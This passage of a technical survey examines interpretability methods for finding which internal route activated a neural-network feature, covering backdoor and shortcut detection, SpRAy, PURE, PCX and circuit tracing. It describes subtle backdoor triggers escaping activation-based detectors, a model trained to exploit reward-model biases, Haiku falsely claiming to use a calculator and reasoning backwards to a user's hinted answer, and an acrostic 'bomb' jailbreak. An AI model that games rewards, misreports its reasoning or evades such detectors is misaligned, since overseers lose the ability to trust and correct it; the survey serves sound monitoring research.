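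With a sparse autoencoder, an even simpler score is the number of features active on the new input that were never active on the trusted set. An investigator can then look up what those features respond to. However, many harmless features are rarely active. A feature that is active on one input in 1,000 has a 61% chance of never appearing in 500 trusted examples. If the autoencoder has 10,000 such features, an ordinary input activates about 10 of them, and about six of those will be absent from the trusted examples. The operator needs a threshold above this background level.

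Johnston and colleagues compared these three scores on language models trained to answer in two ways. The performance of Mahalanobis distance correlated at 0.97 with that of the local outlier factor and at 0.99 with that of the feature count. Combining the scores would therefore give little protection against the failures of any one.

### False clusters and missing traces

Activations reflect everything the network has detected in an input, including much that doesn't affect the feature. For example, the neuron described earlier, with two inputs weighted 0.5 and 1, could have a third input from an earlier unit that responds to boats, with a weight of zero.

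| Input | First unit | Second unit | Boat unit | Neuron's activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 8 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Q | 8 | 0 | 30 | 4 |
| R | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

P and Q activate the neuron by the same route, and R by another. But P is 30 from Q and only 8.9 from R, so an algorithm that looks for two clusters will group P with R and leave Q by itself. Measuring distance from the trusted set would fail in the same way if no trusted image contained a boat. Real networks have this problem too. *PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, 2024) describes a neuron for vegetation on the horizon, where unrelated aeroplanes and boats distorted the distances between the images that activate it.

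One remedy, a simple form of attribution, is to multiply each earlier activation by the neuron's weight on it before clustering. P and Q then both become (4, 0, 0) and R becomes (0, 4, 0), so the clusters match the routes. *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings* (2024) uses this method for neurons in language models.

The opposite error occurs when two routes converge before the layer that the researcher records. If two inputs produce identical activations in that layer, any score computed from it is identical too, so a better clustering algorithm can't separate them. In the three-number circuit, for example, the two maxima can be the same on either route. Complete convergence may be less common in a language model because the residual stream carries earlier results forward, but the remaining difference can still be too small to distinguish from ordinary variation.

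Some backdoor triggers leave only weak traces in the activations. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) reports that clustering separates poisoned and clean images poorly when the trigger is subtle, such as a single changed pixel. Tran and colleagues also used some single-pixel triggers and still removed most of the poisoned images, so one method may detect a trace that another misses. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* points out that an adversary can also evade detectors that rely on activations.

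### Which layer to record

Late layers have worked best for the final output. In tests on digits, Chen and colleagues got better results from the last hidden layer alone than from more layers. Tran and colleagues succeeded with many of the later layers but failed when they applied their method directly to the images. They suggest that training strengthens the signal from a trigger because the trigger predicts the label so well.

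Late layers also seem to lose distinctions that don't matter for the label. Chen and colleagues merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class and poisoned it with 4s, 5s and 6s. Their method separated poisoned from clean images with 99.9% accuracy, although it could have split the class by digit instead. They suspect the network never had to learn the differences between 7, 8 and 9. Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into a class of pets, and their method still removed every poisoned image from that class.

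An internal feature has less of this advantage. A layer midway through a network has to carry information for every later computation, and most of that information may be irrelevant to the feature. The best layers to record would be those between where the routes to the feature diverge and where they converge, but nobody knows in advance which layers those are. They also differ between models. Johnston and colleagues list layer 10 as the best for Mahalanobis distance in one language model and layer 25 in another. Recording every layer makes the detector less likely to miss the difference, but it also adds irrelevant variation.

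### How many clusters to look for

Researchers have clustered the inputs that activate a single feature, mainly to find out whether it responds to several concepts. *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors* (O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues, 2023) took the 100 images that most strongly activated a neuron in an image classifier and clustered them by the activations of the neuron's whole layer. Neuron 35 gave three clusters: apples, sports and a net-like pattern. The net-like cluster contained only three images, and the method discards clusters with fewer than five. Discarding small clusters makes sense for describing the neuron's main concepts, but someone looking for atypical routes would want to keep those three images.

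The same study shows that the number of clusters depends on the method's settings. Neuron 1 responds to underwater scenes, which the method split into general scenes and scuba divers. When the researchers raised the distance at which clusters merge, these two groups became one. Neither result reveals the number of routes. Activations in the neuron's own layer show what else the network detected in each image, but both kinds of scene could activate the neuron through the same earlier units.

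Fixing the number of clusters in advance doesn't solve the problem. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) collected 1,000 texts that strongly activate a feature, converted them to lists of numbers with a separate language model, and grouped them into five clusters with k-means. A second language model described each cluster. For one neuron, almost all of the five descriptions mentioned units of time, so most of the divisions were artificial.

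The researchers tested the descriptions by generating texts that matched them and measuring how well the feature's activation separated these texts from ordinary text. For neurons in the language model GPT-2 XL, the best of the five descriptions averaged an AUROC of 0.85, against 0.64 for an earlier method that gives each neuron one description. Much of this advantage may come from having five attempts, since the best of five descriptions borrowed from other neurons reached 0.65, and a neuron's own five descriptions also averaged 0.65. For sparse features in two other models, the best of five reached only 0.57 and 0.54.

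The clusters also group texts by meaning, not by anything inside the model under study. They could therefore separate texts that activate a neuron by the same route, or combine texts that activate it by different routes. *NeuronScope* (2026) has the same limitation because it also clusters texts by a separate model's representation of them. It uses HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense groups without needing their number set in advance.

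Researchers studying probes can use labelled data instead of clustering. *Probing the Probes* collects 50 false positives, which are inputs that lack the concept but activate the probe, and trains a second probe on their activations. It then compares the two probes' directions to see how much the first relies on spurious correlates. The comparison evaluates the probe as a whole, but it requires knowing which activations were false.

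*DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test of clustering by activations on single neurons. It splits neurons in the image model DINOv2 into parts that each respond to one concept. Its main method clusters the contributions of earlier units, and the paper compares this with clustering raw activations. The raw version did better on a score that measures whether a part's top images have similar activations, which is unsurprising because it builds its parts from those same activations. It did worse when image-reading models judged which sets of images were more coherent, and much worse when one concept had to predict a part's activation on new images. The two versions also constructed their parts differently, so the choice of what to cluster may not explain the whole gap.

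Bağcı and colleagues also use HDBSCAN, which in one run split 673 of the layer's 768 neurons. It still needs a minimum cluster size, which they set at 1,000 of the 400,000 strongest activations they collected for a neuron. A route that produced one in every 1,000 of those activations would account for only 400, too few to form its own cluster.

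## Can attribution to earlier units separate the routes?

In the boat unit example, multiplying each activation by the neuron's weight on it removed irrelevant information that had distorted the clustering. Attribution methods extend this idea to whole networks by scoring how much each earlier unit contributed to a feature's activation on one input. If two inputs activate the feature by the same route, the scores for both should be similar, whatever else the inputs contain.

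### Gradient times activation

The simplest attribution score is

Rᵢ = aᵢ × ∂f/∂aᵢ

Here f is the feature's activation and aᵢ is the activation of earlier unit i. The second factor, the gradient, measures how fast f changes as aᵢ changes slightly. For a ReLU neuron with a positive sum, the gradient is the weight.

Suppose a feature should detect horses. It reads one unit that responds to a horse's shape and another that responds to a watermark common in horse photographs:

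f = ReLU(u₁ + u₂)

| Input | Shape unit u₁ | Watermark unit u₂ | f | Gradient | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse, no watermark | 2 | 0 | 2 | (1, 1) | (2, 0) |
| Car with watermark | 0 | 2 | 2 | (1, 1) | (0, 2) |
| Half-hidden horse, faint watermark | 1 | 1 | 2 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |

We can tell these inputs apart by their attributions, but not by the activation or the gradient alone. The gradient is no help because a little more of either unit would raise f equally. Even someone who doesn't know what the watermark unit responds to can see that the car's scores are far from those of an ordinary horse. Someone who does know can also see that the car activated the feature for the wrong reason. The half-hidden horse's scores are midway between the two, and they don't show whether it has a route of its own.

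### Passing the score down through the layers

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a method from 2015, starts with the feature's activation and divides it among the units that feed the feature, in proportion to their contributions. Each of those units then divides its share among the units that feed it, and so on down to the input. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, give the general rule:

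Rᵢ = Σⱼ [zᵢⱼ / (z₁ⱼ + z₂ⱼ + …)] × Rⱼ

Here zᵢⱼ is the contribution of unit i to unit j in the next layer, usually i's activation times the weight between them. The scores in each layer add up to the activation the user wants to explain.

For example, suppose the watermark unit reads a letter detector with weight 3 and a grey-stroke detector with weight 1, and both detectors have activation 0.5 on the picture of the car. The watermark unit's activation is then 3 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5 = 2. It receives the feature's whole score of 2, and passes 1.5 to the letter detector and 0.5 to the stroke detector. Gradient times activation gives the same scores here, as it does in any ReLU network without added constants.

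The rule becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel. Suppose a unit receives contributions of 10 and −9.9, giving it an activation of 0.1, and has a score of 2 to pass on. The basic rule gives 200 to one input and −198 to the other. A common variant, the ε-rule, adds a small number to the denominator. If that number is 0.1, the scores become 100 and −99, but they add up to 1 instead of 2. Another variant counts only positive contributions, which gives scores of 2 and 0 and hides the inhibiting unit. Because the scores for the same computation differ so much between rules, a comparison of routes has to use one rule throughout.

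### The classifier that recognised horses by a watermark

Lapuschkin and colleagues used LRP to search for unexpected strategies in image classifiers. Their method, Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), has four steps:

1. Compute a map for each image that shows how much each part contributed to the classifier's output.
2. Shrink the maps to a common size, such as 20 × 20.
3. Link each map to the maps most similar to it, and look for groups with many links inside them and few between them.
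4. Use the eigenvalues of a matrix computed from the links to decide which clusters to inspect.

The matrix in step 4 is L = D − W, where W records which maps share a link and D records how many links each map has. L has one eigenvalue of zero for each separate group. For example, if three maps all link to one another and two more link only to each other, the eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2, 3 and 3, and the two zeros indicate two groups. In real data, a few links usually connect the groups, so the user looks for eigenvalues close to zero followed by a jump.

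The best-known result came from a horse classifier trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a widely used photo dataset. It was a Fisher vector model, an older design that summarises small patches of an image statistically. About a fifth of the horse photographs carried a source tag, which had gone unnoticed for years. SpRAy found four clusters: one for horses and riders, one for hurdles and other surroundings of the sport, and two for the tag. Lapuschkin and colleagues found that the classifier no longer recognised a horse after they removed the tag from its photograph, and that it labelled a car as a horse after they added the tag to the car's picture.

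The classifier's average precision on horses was 80.5%, close to the 81.6% of a deep network whose maps centred on the horse and rider, so accuracy did not reveal the classifier's shortcut. But SpRAy showed that the deep network also used a shortcut, recognising aeroplanes partly by the plain blue padding at the edges of the image. The researchers had missed this when they inspected maps by eye.

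All these results are about a classifier's final output. SpRAy split the tagged photographs into two clusters, one upright and one wide, although the classifier relied on the same tag in both. A map of the input shows where the evidence was, so the same evidence in two places can look like two strategies.

### Shortcuts are harder to find than backdoors

Activation clustering and spectral signatures worked well on backdoors, but a watermark on real horses differs from a backdoor because the images are correctly labelled. In *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020) compared the two cases by adding a small grey patch to images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. In the backdoor version, they added the patch to 10% of all images and relabelled those images "airplane". In the shortcut version, they added it to 25% of the real airplanes and left the labels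 unchanged. The spectral method of Tran and colleagues, which scores images along the direction in which activations vary most, had an AUROC of 1.0 on the backdoor and about 0.5 on the shortcut.

A backdoor image of a frog stands out among airplanes because almost everything about it is unusual. The network can classify an airplane with a patch correctly without using the patch, since the rest of the image still shows an airplane. An internal feature's wrong-reason activations could resemble either case, so success on backdoors may be weak evidence that a method can detect subtler shortcuts.

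SpRAy did better on shortcuts but still missed some. Anders and colleagues trained ten networks on handwritten digits, and for each network they coloured 20% of the examples of one digit. SpRAy's clusters clearly separated coloured from white examples for six of the ten digits. In two of the other networks, colour had little effect on the output, so there was little of a shortcut to detect. SpRAy did miss the shortcut in the network trained with coloured 8s. That network often classified other digits as 8 when they had that colour, but its attributions showed no separate cluster.

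A clear cluster doesn't prove that the network used a shortcut, either. When Anders and colleagues attributed the class "swimming trunks" to a hidden layer of an ImageNet classifier, the two most distinct clusters contained valid pictures of swimming trunks. The third contained men's upper bodies, which often accompany swimming trunks but aren't evidence of them. A person had to judge which clusters were legitimate. These results, too, concern the final output, even where the attributions were to hidden units.

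### A reproducibility study

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested SpRAy under harder conditions. They built two datasets of 1,000 images from each of four image collections. In one dataset of each pair, a shortcut matched the correct class on 98% of the images. In the other, one value of the shortcut, such as a dark background, appeared in half of one class but only 2% of the other. A ninth dataset, of ovarian follicles, had a natural shortcut that matched the correct class on 82% of the images. They trained an image classifier on each dataset and tried to use SpRAy to sort the images by whether the shortcut was present.

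The counts below cover the four datasets with the 98% shortcut and the follicles. They follow from the group sizes and accuracies that Delzer and Bender report. An exception is an image whose shortcut points to the wrong class.

| Images | Shortcut | Exceptions | Found | Other images wrongly included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, dark or bright | background brightness | 20 | 19 | 2 |
| Faces, smiling or not | opacity of a watermark | 20 | 13 | 29 |
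| Tissue, healthy or cancerous | colour cast from the hospital | 20 | 8 (one class only) | 3 |
| Follicles, early or growing | size | 239 | 162 | 75 |
| Faces, blond or not | gender | 20 | no usable clusters | – |

SpRAy was reliable only for the squares, where the shortcut was simple and easy to see. In the watermark test, it put 30 non-smiling faces in the group with an opaque watermark, but only six belonged there. This is surprising because SpRAy's original success was detecting a watermark. In this dataset, though, every image had a watermark and only its opacity varied.

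To get these results, Delzer and Bender had to draw the cluster boundaries by hand on two-dimensional plots, because automatic clustering almost never produced usable groups. They also knew which shortcut they were looking for, and they doubt that someone without that knowledge could have got the same results. Unplanned patterns sometimes dominated the plots. In the tissue images, for example, the clusters followed a black bar that covered part of some pictures from one hospital.

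Delzer and Bender then tried to repair the classifiers. They measured accuracy separately for each combination of class and shortcut, and averaged the results. One repair method, RR-ClArC, retrains the classifier to be less sensitive to the shortcut. On the follicles, it raised the average from 72.5% to 79.8% with the true groups, but lowered it to 68.8% with SpRAy's groups.

Counterfactual knowledge distillation was the most consistent repair, and it didn't need groups. It alters images until the classifier changes its answer. A teacher then checks whether the correct answer has really changed, and if it hasn't, the altered image goes into the training data with its original label. The teacher was a model trained on balanced data, used in place of a human expert. The method had the highest average accuracy on six of nine datasets, and it raised average accuracy from 51.3% to 79.6% on the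 smiling faces with the 98% shortcut. All of these results concern final outputs, and the repairs change the classifier without determining which route it took on a given image.

### Splitting one neuron by its causes

PURE (Dreyer et al., 2024) is the most direct attempt to separate the routes to an internal feature. Its hypothesis is that a neuron responds to several unrelated things because several circuits share it. If so, each circuit should produce a recognisable pattern of contributions from the layer below.

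PURE takes the 100 images that activate a neuron most strongly and attributes each activation to the units one layer down, using gradient times activation. It then groups the images by their attribution scores using k-means, usually into two clusters. The centre of each cluster defines a "virtual neuron", which stands for one of the original neuron's meanings. PURE assigns a new image to the virtual neuron whose centre is closest to the image's attribution scores.

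Dreyer and colleagues tested PURE on the second-to-last layer of three image classifiers, ResNet-34, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101. PURE split one neuron into separate units for lipstick and wild boar, another into units for printed letters and orcas, and a third into units for badgers and for the ketchup and mustard on a hot dog. Not every neuron needed splitting, since in ResNet-50 only a few hundred of the 2,048 neurons were activated most by images that fell into clearly different visual groups.

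The researchers compared PURE with the method of O'Mahony and colleagues, which clusters the activations of the neuron's own layer. They cropped each image to the part relevant to the neuron and used CLIP to measure how similar the crops were. A good split should group similar crops and separate dissimilar ones. PURE did better than activation clustering in all three networks, with two, three, four or five clusters. It came close to a method that clustered the crops directly using DINOv2, an image model built for such comparisons.

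The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of attribution, because the two methods also read different layers. PURE uses the layer below the neuron, which contains its immediate causes, while O'Mahony's method uses the neuron's own layer. Clustering the raw activations of the lower layer would have been a fairer test. Both methods were also scored on crops chosen with LRP, which may have favoured PURE, the attribution-based method.

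### Images that look alike can take different routes

The larger problem with the evaluation is that CLIP measures how images look, and images can look alike without sharing a route. For example, a picture of a dog and its mirror image would be very similar by CLIP's measure, but they would activate InceptionV1's dog-head detector through its separate left-facing and right-facing pathways. A method that correctly separated them could get a poor score.

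Images that look different can also share a route. One ResNet-50 neuron seems to respond to triangular shapes, including dogs' ears and the sails of toy windmills, yet CLIP still separates the dogs from the windmills. Dreyer and colleagues acknowledge this case and ask whether the goal should be to separate images by appearance or by what they mean to the model. Neither goal suits route detection, because two images with the same meaning to the model can activate the neuron through different units. A proper test would need a network whose routes the experimenter already knows.

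### What PURE would miss

PURE always returns as many clusters as the user requests. Dreyer and colleagues found neurons with three apparent meanings that two clusters couldn't separate properly. Rare routes are harder to separate. If 1.4% of a neuron's strongest activations come through an atypical route, the top 100 images will contain one or two examples on average, usually too few to form a cluster. A route that activates the neuron only moderately may not appear among those images.

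PURE also assigns each new image to the nearest centre, even if the image fits none of them. Suppose the horse feature has a third input, and the known centres are (2, 0, 0) for shape and (0, 2, 0) for the watermark. An image with attributions (0, 0, 2) is equally far from both, but PURE would still assign it to one of them.

Differences in strength can cause mistakes even when there are only two routes. If the shape centre is (10, 0) and the watermark centre is (0, 3), a weak activation with attributions (2, 0) is 8 away from the shape centre but only 3.6 from the watermark centre. PURE would assign it to the watermark, although all of its score came from the shape unit. Dividing each list of scores by its total would fix this example because only the proportions would matter.

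The method also traces attributions back only one layer. If something other than a horse activates the shape unit, the horse feature's attributions are still (2, 0), because the routes have already converged at that unit. Dreyer and colleagues suggest clustering whole circuits instead. Attribution graphs, which follow contributions through many layers, are one way to get the data for this.

### Flagging unusual attributions

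An earlier method by some of the same researchers does allow for "none of these". Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, introduced prototypical concept-based explanations, or PCX, which compare how a classifier reached one prediction with how it usually reaches that prediction. For each training image of a class, PCX attributes the class score to the neurons of a chosen layer. It then describes the resulting lists of scores, ν, as a mixture of several bell-shaped clusters:

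p(ν) = λ₁N(ν; μ₁, Σ₁) + λ₂N(ν; μ₂, Σ₂) + …

Each N is a normal distribution with its own centre μ and covariance Σ, and each λ is that cluster's share. The centres are the "prototypes", the typical ways of reaching the prediction. A new prediction is suspicious if p(ν) is low. A mixture avoids the main weakness of plain Mahalanobis distance, which can make an input between two clusters look typical.

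The difference ν − μ also helps explain an alarm. In one example, it showed that a flamingo prediction relied more than usual on water and less than usual on the colour red.

PCX was better at detecting outliers when it used attributions rather than activations. The researchers took 20 ImageNet classes in groups of related animals, such as cats, and tested whether PCX could distinguish members of one class from the others. With LRP attributions, the AUROC averaged over layers was 0.71, 0.79 and 0.83 in three networks. With activations, it was between 0.54 and 0.61.

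The researchers also tested bird classifiers on images of textures, places and other things that weren't birds. PCX had an average AUROC of 0.98, against 0.81 for Mahalanobis distance on activations and 0.92 for a simple check of the classifier's confidence. But on two other datasets, a method based only on the classifier's outputs did slightly better than PCX on average.

Both tests examine class predictions, not activations of an internal feature. The anomalies were also different animals or unrelated scenes, which are unusual inputs however the classifier processed them. Neither test measures how well PCX flags a familiar output reached by an unfamiliar route.

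The ImageNet class "carton" comes closer to that question, with a less encouraging result. The most important concept in the typical "carton" prediction was a grey watermark of Chinese characters. PCX therefore counts a picture with this watermark as normal, even though the watermark is the wrong reason to predict "carton". PCX did find an unusual cluster of cartons with cats inside, where cat features made the classifier more confident. But when Dreyer and colleagues increased the number of prototypes, these images got their own prototype and were no longer outliers. The right number of prototypes is as unclear as the right number of routes, and estimates of Σ become unstable when a cluster contains few examples.

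One could adapt PCX to an internal feature by attributing that feature's activation instead of a class score. The training images would then be the trusted set. The car with attributions (0, 2) would be an outlier if the trusted set contained only plain horses, but less of an outlier if it contained many horses whose scores came mainly from the watermark.

### Tracing a sparse feature back to the image

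Attribution to image regions can also correct a misleading label for an internal feature. People often label a feature in an image model by looking at where it is most active, but in a transformer this can mislead them because attention moves information between image patches. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (Han, Kim and Kwak, 2025) uses a method called CaFE to trace the activations of sparse autoencoder features in CLIP back to the patches that produced them. CaFE does this with a version of LRP adapted to attention.

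One feature, labelled "Despair", was most active on a patch of background floor. The attributions pointed to spilled pills elsewhere in the picture, and the feature activated only when the pills appeared together with a frowning face. Someone who looked only at the floor could not have told what the feature detected.

To check the attributions, Han and colleagues started with a blank image and added patches from the original in order of importance. The feature's activation recovered faster when they ranked patches by attribution than by where the feature was active. The LRP version also beat three other attribution methods. This test gives stronger evidence than similarity between images because it measures how the feature responds when the input changes.

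Han and colleagues then inspected the first 100 features in each layer by hand. Features that were active far from their evidence were rare in early layers but made up about 14% of the sample in layer 22. The researchers admit that judging which features belonged in this group was subjective.

CaFE explains one activation at a time and doesn't group activations by route. Its maps could distinguish a route that uses a horse's body from one that uses a watermark in the corner. They would be less useful if two routes used the same patches, for instance if one unit responded to the shape of a face and another to its skin texture. Distinguishing those routes requires attribution to the units between the input and the feature.

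### Causes that leave no contribution

Attribution has a blind spot for routes that depend on something being absent. A unit with an activation of zero always gets a score of zero, even if its silence is the reason the feature is active. The three-number circuit shows how serious this can be. Let M₁ be the larger of a and b, and M₂ the larger of b and c. For whole numbers, a ReLU network can check whether they are equal by computing

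output = ReLU(1 − ReLU(M₁ − M₂) − ReLU(M₂ − M₁))

When the maxima are equal, both inner terms are zero and the output is 1. Gradient times activation therefore gives both inner units a score of zero on both (31, 60, 12), where b is the largest number, and (60, 12, 60), which takes the rare route. The whole output comes from the constant 1. Tracing further back doesn't help, because the inner units have no score to pass on.

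The difference reappears if we attribute M₁ instead of the output. Since M₁ = b + ReLU(a − b), its two contributions are 60 and 0 on the typical input and 12 and 48 on the rare one. But a researcher would have to know that M₁ was worth examining, and the attributions of the output don't show that it is.

Contribution scores also don't show whether a particular unit was necessary to activate the feature. If the shape and watermark units are both at 2, each gets half the credit, although either alone could have activated the feature.

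## What does circuit tracing show about why a feature activated?

PURE traces a neuron's activation back by one layer, while circuit tracing follows contributions through every layer of a language model, from the words of a prompt to the next word the model produces. The result is an attribution graph, in which most nodes are features active on that prompt and each edge is a direct contribution from one node to a later one. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Anthropic, introduced the best-known version.

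### A readable substitute for the model

Language models alternate between attention layers and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers. Attention layers move information between tokens, which are words or parts of words. MLP layers consist of neurons and process the information at each token separately.

Ameisen and colleagues replace the MLP neurons with features from a cross-layer transcoder. An ordinary transcoder replaces one MLP layer, while each feature in a cross-layer transcoder reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the outputs of that layer's MLP and all later MLPs. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token.

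Letting features write to many layers shortens the graphs. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder needed Copenhagen features only in the first layer.

This substitute is too inaccurate to study by itself. In an 18-layer test model, it predicted the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts, which excluded the easiest ones. The researchers therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt. At every layer, they add error terms that make up the difference between the transcoder and the original. They also freeze the attention patterns, which set how much information each token receives from the others, and the denominators used to normalise activations at their original values. On that prompt, the local replacement model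 has exactly the same activations and outputs as the original.

### The sum of the incoming edges

With attention and normalisation frozen, one feature affects a later one only through addition and multiplication by constants. The edge from a source feature to a target feature is the source's activation, a, times a weight, w, which adds up all the direct paths between them through attention and the residual stream. The target's pre-activation, meaning its value before the feature's threshold applies, is the sum of its incoming edges:

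h = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + a₃w₃ + …

The sum includes edges from earlier features, from the tokens of the prompt, and from the error terms. Each edge is a gradient times an activation, as in simpler attribution methods, but here the edges add up exactly.

For example, suppose a "known answer" feature should signal that the model knows the answer to a question. In this invented case, it has three sources:

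| Source | Weight | Activation, prompt 1 | Edge, prompt 1 | Activation, prompt 2 | Edge, prompt 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled fact | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Familiar name | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 8 | 4 |
| Question from a user | −0.5 | 2 | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| Total | | | 3 | | 3 |

The feature's activation is 3 on both prompts, as long as its threshold is below 3. Most of the support comes from a recalled fact on the first prompt, and all of it comes from a familiar name on the second. To find out why the "familiar name" feature was active, we can look at its incoming edges, then at the edges into those earlier features, and so on back to the prompt. Two routes that converge one layer below the feature may therefore still look different further back in the graph.

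Anthropic usually traces its graphs backwards from an output token. But the sum holds for every feature in the graph, so a researcher can also trace backwards from an internal feature.

### Several routes to one feature

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), by the same team, applies the method to Haiku. Some of the cases show what activated an internal feature. One prompt described a pregnant patient with high blood pressure and abdominal pain, and asked which other symptom to check for. Features that respond most strongly to the word "preeclampsia", a dangerous complication of pregnancy, were active although the prompt never used that word. Their largest inputs came from features for pregnancy, followed by those for blood pressure. A feature for this condition can therefore activate because the text names it or because the symptoms suggest it,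 and both routes are sound.

In another medical prompt, features for acute coronary syndrome were active but received only weak input from the features for the symptoms in the prompt. The graph left their activation largely unexplained.

Arithmetic shows why some features need several routes. Haiku has features that promote a number ending in 5, and these receive input from separate features for "6 + 9" and "7 + 8". Ameisen and colleagues explain why the model can't do without such intermediate features. Suppose a feature simply adds a contribution from the first number to a contribution from the second. Its pre-activations then satisfy

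h(1, 4) + h(2, 3) = h(1, 3) + h(2, 4).

If the feature is active on both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, the left side is positive, so at least one term on the right must be positive. The feature would then also respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, and couldn't be a detector for sums of 5.

The researchers found these inputs from the transcoder's weights, which don't depend on the prompt. The weights could in principle show every direct route to a feature, but many large weights have no effect because they connect features that are never active together. One remedy multiplies each weight by the source's average activation when the target is active, counting cases more when the target is strongly active. This makes the list easier to read but ranks rare routes lower. Suppose two sources have the same weight of 1 and the same activation of 10 when they activate the target, but one accounts for 98.6% of the target's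 activations and the other for 1.4%. If the target is equally active each time, their scores are 9.86 and 0.14.

Anthropic deliberately trained a model to exploit the biases of a reward model, a program that scores answers during training. In ordinary documents, one of the trained model's features was active almost only where the text discussed those biases, but in chats it was active on all 100 short messages the researchers tried, whatever the subject. Without the chat format, the same messages activated it only once. In the graphs, this feature and related ones received most of their input from features for the chat format and for AI.

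The probability that the model would add an unrequested closing verse to a poem fell from about 48% to 12% when this group of features was suppressed. The first feature would raise a false alarm in every chat if it were used to detect text about reward-model biases, but it might be right to activate if it were used to detect the model's tendency to exploit those biases.

### A familiar name without a known answer

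Lindsey and colleagues also found real "known answer" features, which affect whether Haiku responds that it doesn't know the answer. By default, the chat format activates a group of "can't answer" features. When someone asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, features for Jordan activate "known answer" and "known entity" features, which inhibit the "can't answer" group. For Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name, nothing inhibits that group, and the model's response is an apology.

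The researchers then asked Haiku to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. Haiku named a famous paper that Karpathy didn't write. Several of the "known answer" features from the Jordan prompt were active, although more weakly. When the researchers asked the same question about Josh Batson, who is less well known, none of these features were active and Haiku declined to name a paper.

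Interventions supported this account of what the features do. Activating the "known answer" features on the Batkin and Batson prompts made the model invent answers. Suppressing them on the Karpathy prompt strengthened the "can't answer" features and eventually led to a refusal. But activating the "unknown name" features on the Jordan prompt was not enough to cause a refusal. The interventions also generally had to be much stronger than the features' natural activations. The researchers concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

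The evidence about why the features activated is weaker. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Haiku recognised Karpathy's name, but they changed the "known answer" features rather than whatever had activated them. A familiar name may also be what usually activates these features, in which case comparing this route with the usual one would not reveal a problem. An operator would instead have to check whether any recalled fact about Karpathy's papers helped activate them, as in the first row of the invented table.

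### Three ways to produce a reasoning step

Language models often write out their reasoning before answering, but the written steps may not describe the computation. Lindsey and colleagues compared three cases, all about the model's output.

In the first case, Haiku had to find the square root of 0.64, and the graph showed it computing the square root of 64. In the second, it had to find cos(23423), which it can't compute directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, but it didn't have one, and the graph showed no sign of a calculation. In the third, it needed the same cosine, but the user said they had worked out the whole problem and got 4. The next step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so Haiku divided 4 by 5 and gave the cosine as 0.8. The square root of 0.64 is also 0.8, so Haiku reached the same number by different routes in the first and third cases.

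Suppressing the features for "4", "5" or division by 5 in the third case moved the answer away from 0.8. When the researchers changed the user's suggested answer, Haiku's backwards reasoning always ended at the new suggestion. On the square root problem, Haiku still reached the correct answer, despite some second-guessing. These tests are good evidence that the suggestion determined the answer when Haiku worked backwards, but not on the square root problem.

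The evidence for the second case is mostly that the graph shows no calculation, but the graph could have missed one. The researchers also had a clear idea of what to look for before they traced these prompts, and an auditor without one would have a harder task. The graph also could not explain why Haiku used the user's suggestion, because that depends on attention.

### Why attention moved the information

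Circuit tracing freezes attention patterns, so its graphs show which tokens a feature's input came from, but not why the model attended to those tokens. Suppose a user asks when the Second World War ended and offers 1945 as option B. The graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the prompt, but the same edge could appear whether the model chose B because 1945 is correct or because the user had hinted at B.

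Freezing attention can also change the result of an intervention. In one test, a prompt hid the word "bomb" in the initials of a phrase and asked how to make one. Haiku began to comply, then refused at the start of its second sentence. The researchers suppressed the features that respond to a new sentence. Haiku still refused when they froze attention, but continued to comply when they let attention change in response to the suppression.

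In Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Anthropic researchers added attention to the graphs. A model has many attention heads, each of which scores how relevant an earlier token is to the current one. If the current token has features with activations aᵢ, and the earlier token has features with activations bⱼ, the head's score is

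S = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ bⱼ mᵢⱼ + terms for biases and errors,

where mᵢⱼ measures how strongly that head matches feature i with feature j. The largest terms show which pairs of features drew the head's attention. The method also divides each edge between features among the heads that carried it.

In the multiple-choice example, the important heads attended more to tokens with active "correct answer" features. Suppressing those features on option B and adding them to another option changed Haiku's answer. In another example, Haiku completed "Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally", a name from the previous sentence. The relevant heads attended to "Sally" partly because of features for names in general and partly because of features for names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers removed the aunt-and-uncle features from those heads' input, Haiku predicted common names for aunts instead.

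In a similar prompt about "Aunt Mary Sue", attention made two separate matches. One linked "Mary" to the token that had followed "Mary" earlier, and the other linked features for the names of aunts and uncles. So attention can itself have several routes to the same token.

The number of possible chains of heads between two features grows exponentially with the number of layers between them. To avoid this, Kamath and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder at every layer instead of a cross-layer transcoder. This makes the steps through the MLP layers nonlinear, so the explanation of a step may hold only for activations close to those on the original prompt. How much a head attends to one token also depends on the scores of the others, so a head may have read a token because another scored poorly. The method provides the scores for every token, but a person still has to find the ones that mattered.

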